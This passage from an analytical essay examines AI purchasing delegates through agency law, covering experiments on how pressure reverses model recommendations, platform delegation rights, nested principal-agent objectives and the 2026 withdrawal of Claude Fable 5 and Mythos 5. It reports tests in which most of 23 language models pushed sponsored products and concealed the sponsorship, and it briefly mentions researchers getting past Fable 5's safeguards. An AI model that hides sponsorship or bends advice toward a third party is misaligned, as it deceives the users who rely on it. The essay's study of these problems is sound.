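| **Llama before alignment** | 10 of 20 | 58% → 43% under pressure | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
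| **Llama after alignment** | 19 of 20 | 92% → 82% | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| **GPT** | 20 of 20 | 100% → 74% | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| **Claude** | 20 of 20 | 100% → 98% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

On the question about working conditions, GPT and Claude both always recommended switching suppliers when there was no pressure. When the company was close to bankruptcy, Claude still always recommended it, but GPT never did. A firm choosing between these models would also have been choosing a supplier policy, probably without knowing it.

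Park explains the differences with a threshold. Suppose a vendor's training limits how far context can move a model's answers from where they start. If *p* is the probability of the cautious answer without pressure, the smallest movement that could bring the model to an even split is

*reversal threshold = −½ ln[4p(1 − p)]*

The threshold is measured in nats, a unit for how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and about 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. It triples between 0.90 and 0.99 because the other answer has to become five times as likely at 0.90 and 50 times as likely at 0.99.

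Llama's results after alignment fit this pattern. At least one kind of pressure reversed its recommendation in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3, in two of the six between 0.3 and 1, and in none of the nine above 1. But the threshold is only the amount of movement a reversal needs, and customers can't see how much the training allows. GPT and Claude both started at 100 per cent caution in every dilemma, yet GPT reversed 15 times and Claude once. A customer therefore has to test a model under pressure, and Park recommends repeating the tests after every update.

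The fall in Llama's reversal rate from 66.7 to 8.8 per cent probably exaggerates how much alignment reduced its flexibility. The unaligned model's answers were split almost evenly, so a small shift could reverse its preference. With only 50 answers per condition, chance alone could account for some of its reversals. Pressure moved its answers by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the aligned version, a much smaller difference than the reversal rates suggest. GPT's answers moved by 26 points. The training that Park studied also taught Llama to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vendor's values.

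The models were small, newer systems have since overtaken them, and the prompts were simple. Park also gave the models reasons but never orders. If the manager told her delegate to keep the current supplier, it would very probably do so. The experiment is more informative about the choices that residual rights cover, those nobody has mentioned to the delegate. It also tests responsiveness to changed circumstances, not to a changed instruction.

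Removing the vendor's alignment training wouldn't give the user these choices either. In a second experiment, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a business decision. The unaligned version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time. After alignment this fell to 28 per cent, while customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The aligned version's rankings were about as lopsided, but they favoured different groups. A firm using the unaligned version would have adopted priorities from the model's training text, which no one at the firm had chosen.

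### When a model should hold firm

Many people would be glad that some recommendations are hard to reverse. In another of Park's dilemmas, tests at a food company show contamination that is rising but still below the legal limit. Claude recommended halting production in all 200 answers, and GPT did so in 199. The people who will eat the food can't write the model's prompts, so a limit in the vendor's training may be the only part of the system that protects them. Such a limit can also protect a manager from a decision she makes in a bad week and later regrets.

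This argument is much stronger for some limits than for others. Neither commercial model reversed any recommendation about physical safety or honesty. GPT reversed in 78 per cent of cases about the welfare of third parties, such as contractors and suppliers' workers, and Claude in 11 per cent. Firms ordinarily decide for themselves whether to give long-term contractors employee benefits, and a vendor has a weaker claim to settle that question than to stop the sale of contaminated food.

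Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that undivided loyalty to a single user could be dangerous, because an AI with such loyalty would ignore the vendor's safeguards. Human agents have a more limited legal duty, since they have to obey only lawful instructions. They must still put their principal's interests ahead of their own and everyone else's, and Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI delegate can meet this standard.

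### Why agency law's two parties are not enough

Agency law treats every agency relationship as one between two parties, a principal and an agent. The principal asks the agent to act for her and keeps a right of control, and the agent agrees. The law divides even a large organisation's chain of command into such pairs. Outsiders can bribe or persuade a human agent, but he still does his own reasoning.

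An AI delegate doesn't fit this pattern because several companies may have shaped its reasoning before the user gives it a task. One company might train the model, another host it, and a third write the purchasing software around it. The manager may have a contract with only one of them. If her delegate starts preferring one brand of bearings, she can't tell whether the training, the software or something the delegate read caused the change.

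Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some models promoted payday loans when the deployer told them to in its standing instructions (the system prompt). The deployer, not the AI, would have gained at the expense of a customer who took out such a loan.

The same division makes it hard to assign blame. Without internal records, a court can't easily tell whether a harmful recommendation came from careless testing, a risk someone knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off between two dangers. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing legal duties among the companies involved, as US law does for investment advisers, brokers and the custodians who hold clients' assets. They also suggest that when a company controls the evidence, the law could presume that company responsible unless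 it shows otherwise. Rules like these would help the manager recover her losses and might make vendors more careful, but they wouldn't let her decide what the delegate does next.

### The platform where the delegate works

A delegate often has to work inside an account on somebody else's platform. An online marketplace may let the manager search and buy by hand but forbid her to have an AI do it for her. *Delegation Rights* is about who should control that choice. The right it discusses is narrow. The account holder could withdraw it at any time, and the delegate would act in her name and do only what she is already allowed to do herself. The right would not let the delegate bypass security systems or copy the marketplace's data.

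The paper models bargaining between a user, an AI provider and a platform. Some invented figures show how it works, in thousands of dollars a month. If the manufacturer, the vendor and the marketplace all cooperate, they create 60. The manufacturer and the marketplace can create 24 without the AI, and the vendor and the marketplace can create 12 without the manufacturer. What the manufacturer and the vendor can create without the marketplace's cooperation depends on who controls delegation:

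- **Platform control.** The marketplace can block the delegate, so they create nothing.
- **User control.** The law protects the delegate's access, so they create 18 even if the marketplace won't help.

The model divides the 60 by the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. For the manufacturer, this gives

*share = (2 × 60 + value with vendor + 24 − 2 × 12) ÷ 6*

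| | Manufacturer | Vendor | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform control** | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| **User control** | 23 | 17 | 20 |

All three cooperate in both cases, so nobody goes without the marketplace's help. The marketplace still gains 6 from being able to block the delegate.

Platform control also discourages investment, through the same hold-up problem as in the power plant and coal mine example. Suppose the manufacturer could spend 2.5 a month on adapting its ordering to the delegate. This would raise the total from 60 to 66, and would also add 6 to what the manufacturer and the vendor could create without the marketplace. The manufacturer would get back 3 under user control but only 2 under platform control, so it would invest only under user control.

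User control has a different weakness. Automated buyers can overload a marketplace, make fraud harder to detect or expose other people's data. In this model, the vendor bears only a third of such harm. A safeguard that costs the vendor 2 and prevents harm of 3 therefore saves the vendor only 1, so the vendor doesn't build it.

*Delegation Rights* proposes a compromise called certified delegation. A platform can't refuse an AI agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a published safety standard, but it may block one that doesn't. In the example, certification is worth 3 to the vendor, the difference between 14 and 17. If the standard requires only the safeguard, building it now brings the vendor 4 at a cost of 2. A standard that costs too much to meet would leave vendors uncertified and return everyone to platform control.

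The paper's simulations favour certification, but they are weak evidence because they use invented values, and some of the reported output and risk figures don't match the paper's own formulas. The reasoning about bargaining doesn't depend on the simulations, and it also explains why one rule may not suit every platform. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, while an agent in a private messaging service reads messages from other people who never agreed to it.

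Certification would also create another holder of residual rights, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe. A platform knows its systems best but may want to keep out rivals to its own AI assistant. Governments have less reason to favour one company but may be slow to update their rules. The paper leans towards independent auditors under public supervision, at least where the platform competes with the companies whose agents it would judge.

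### When the user is also an agent

The manager is also an agent, since she buys for the manufacturer. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, study a similar chain, in which a client hires a wealth manager who instructs an AI. They assume that the AI has no aims of its own and carries out its specification exactly, so any conflict of interest is between the client and the wealth manager.

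The wealth manager steers the AI by writing its objective instead of by paying it:

*score = w × client's outcome + (1 − w) × manager's outcome*

In one example, an AI chooses between two services. One is worth 1 to the client and 0.5 to the manager, and the other is worth 0.75 to the client and 1 to the manager. The AI recommends the service that is better for the client if *w*, the weight on the client's outcome, is above two-thirds, and the other if it is below. A client who sees only the recommendation can't tell which weight produced it. Knowing the weight can also mislead the client, because its effect depends on how the two outcomes are scaled. If the formula measures the manager's outcome in much smaller units than the client's, the AI can still favour the manager with *w* at 0.95.

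Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decisions for four invented clients, partly using real exchange rates and bond yields. In six of the eight, the AI chose a more expensive level of service than was best for the client. The clients gave up between €1,178 and €2,264 each, and the managers gained between €3,062 and €10,381. The AI followed its specification every time, so the clients' losses came entirely from the weight in the objective.

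Some information also failed to reach the AI. When it didn't know about a client's debts, two of its recommendations left the client short of cash. When the manager passed on the wrong weight, four choices changed. In these cases the AI knew less than the people it served, which is the reverse of the usual agency problem. Greater capability alone would not have enabled it to know what they had left out.

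The simulation used invented clients and assumed that the AI had no aims of its own, so it can't show how often any of this happens. But it shows that a perfectly obedient AI can still leave the client worse off. The same could happen at the manufacturer. If the manager gets blamed for late deliveries but not for high prices, she might tell the delegate to avoid delays at almost any price. The delegate would overpay on her instructions, and the firm's owners might blame the AI. Kurz and colleagues recommend writing the weight down, recording how much the client gives up, and having someone other than the manager review both.

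### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

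American customers therefore lost models that the government hadn't forbidden them to use. The government decided that foreigners should lose access, Anthropic decided how to comply, and customers had no part in either decision. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, remarked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had written his newsletter without Fable 5, "not that I had any choice in the matter".

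The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, while a White House official called the order a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules a strained fit. Such rules assume that something moves from one country to another, and Tech Policy Press points out that these models stay on servers in the United States while customers abroad use them. Customers lost access within hours, so these objections did not help them at the time.

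On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. It described the return as gradual and said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for US organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

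If the manufacturer's delegate had run on Fable 5, the manager would have had the same account, instructions and right to overrule it on Saturday as on Friday, but by Saturday she would have had no delegate to instruct. Anthropic held the power to exclude, which Hart and Moore saw as an owner's essential power, and the state could compel Anthropic to use it.

The power to stop a delegate is narrower than the power to direct it. The order could have halted the manufacturer's purchases, but it couldn't have moved them to a supplier the government preferred. A vendor has more influence over that choice, because retraining can change which suppliers a delegate tends to choose. So even if the state can overrule the vendor, the vendor may have more effect on what the delegate buys in an ordinary month.

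The federal government may since have gained a say over models before they reach customers. The Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models in August 2026 without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this framework is voluntary in name only.

A firm can't stop a government or a vendor from withdrawing a model, but it can keep another way to place orders. A rival vendor's newest model might not have been an adequate backup, since DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the June order named only two models, so a manufacturer could have carried on if it had kept an older model working or retained a few human buyers.
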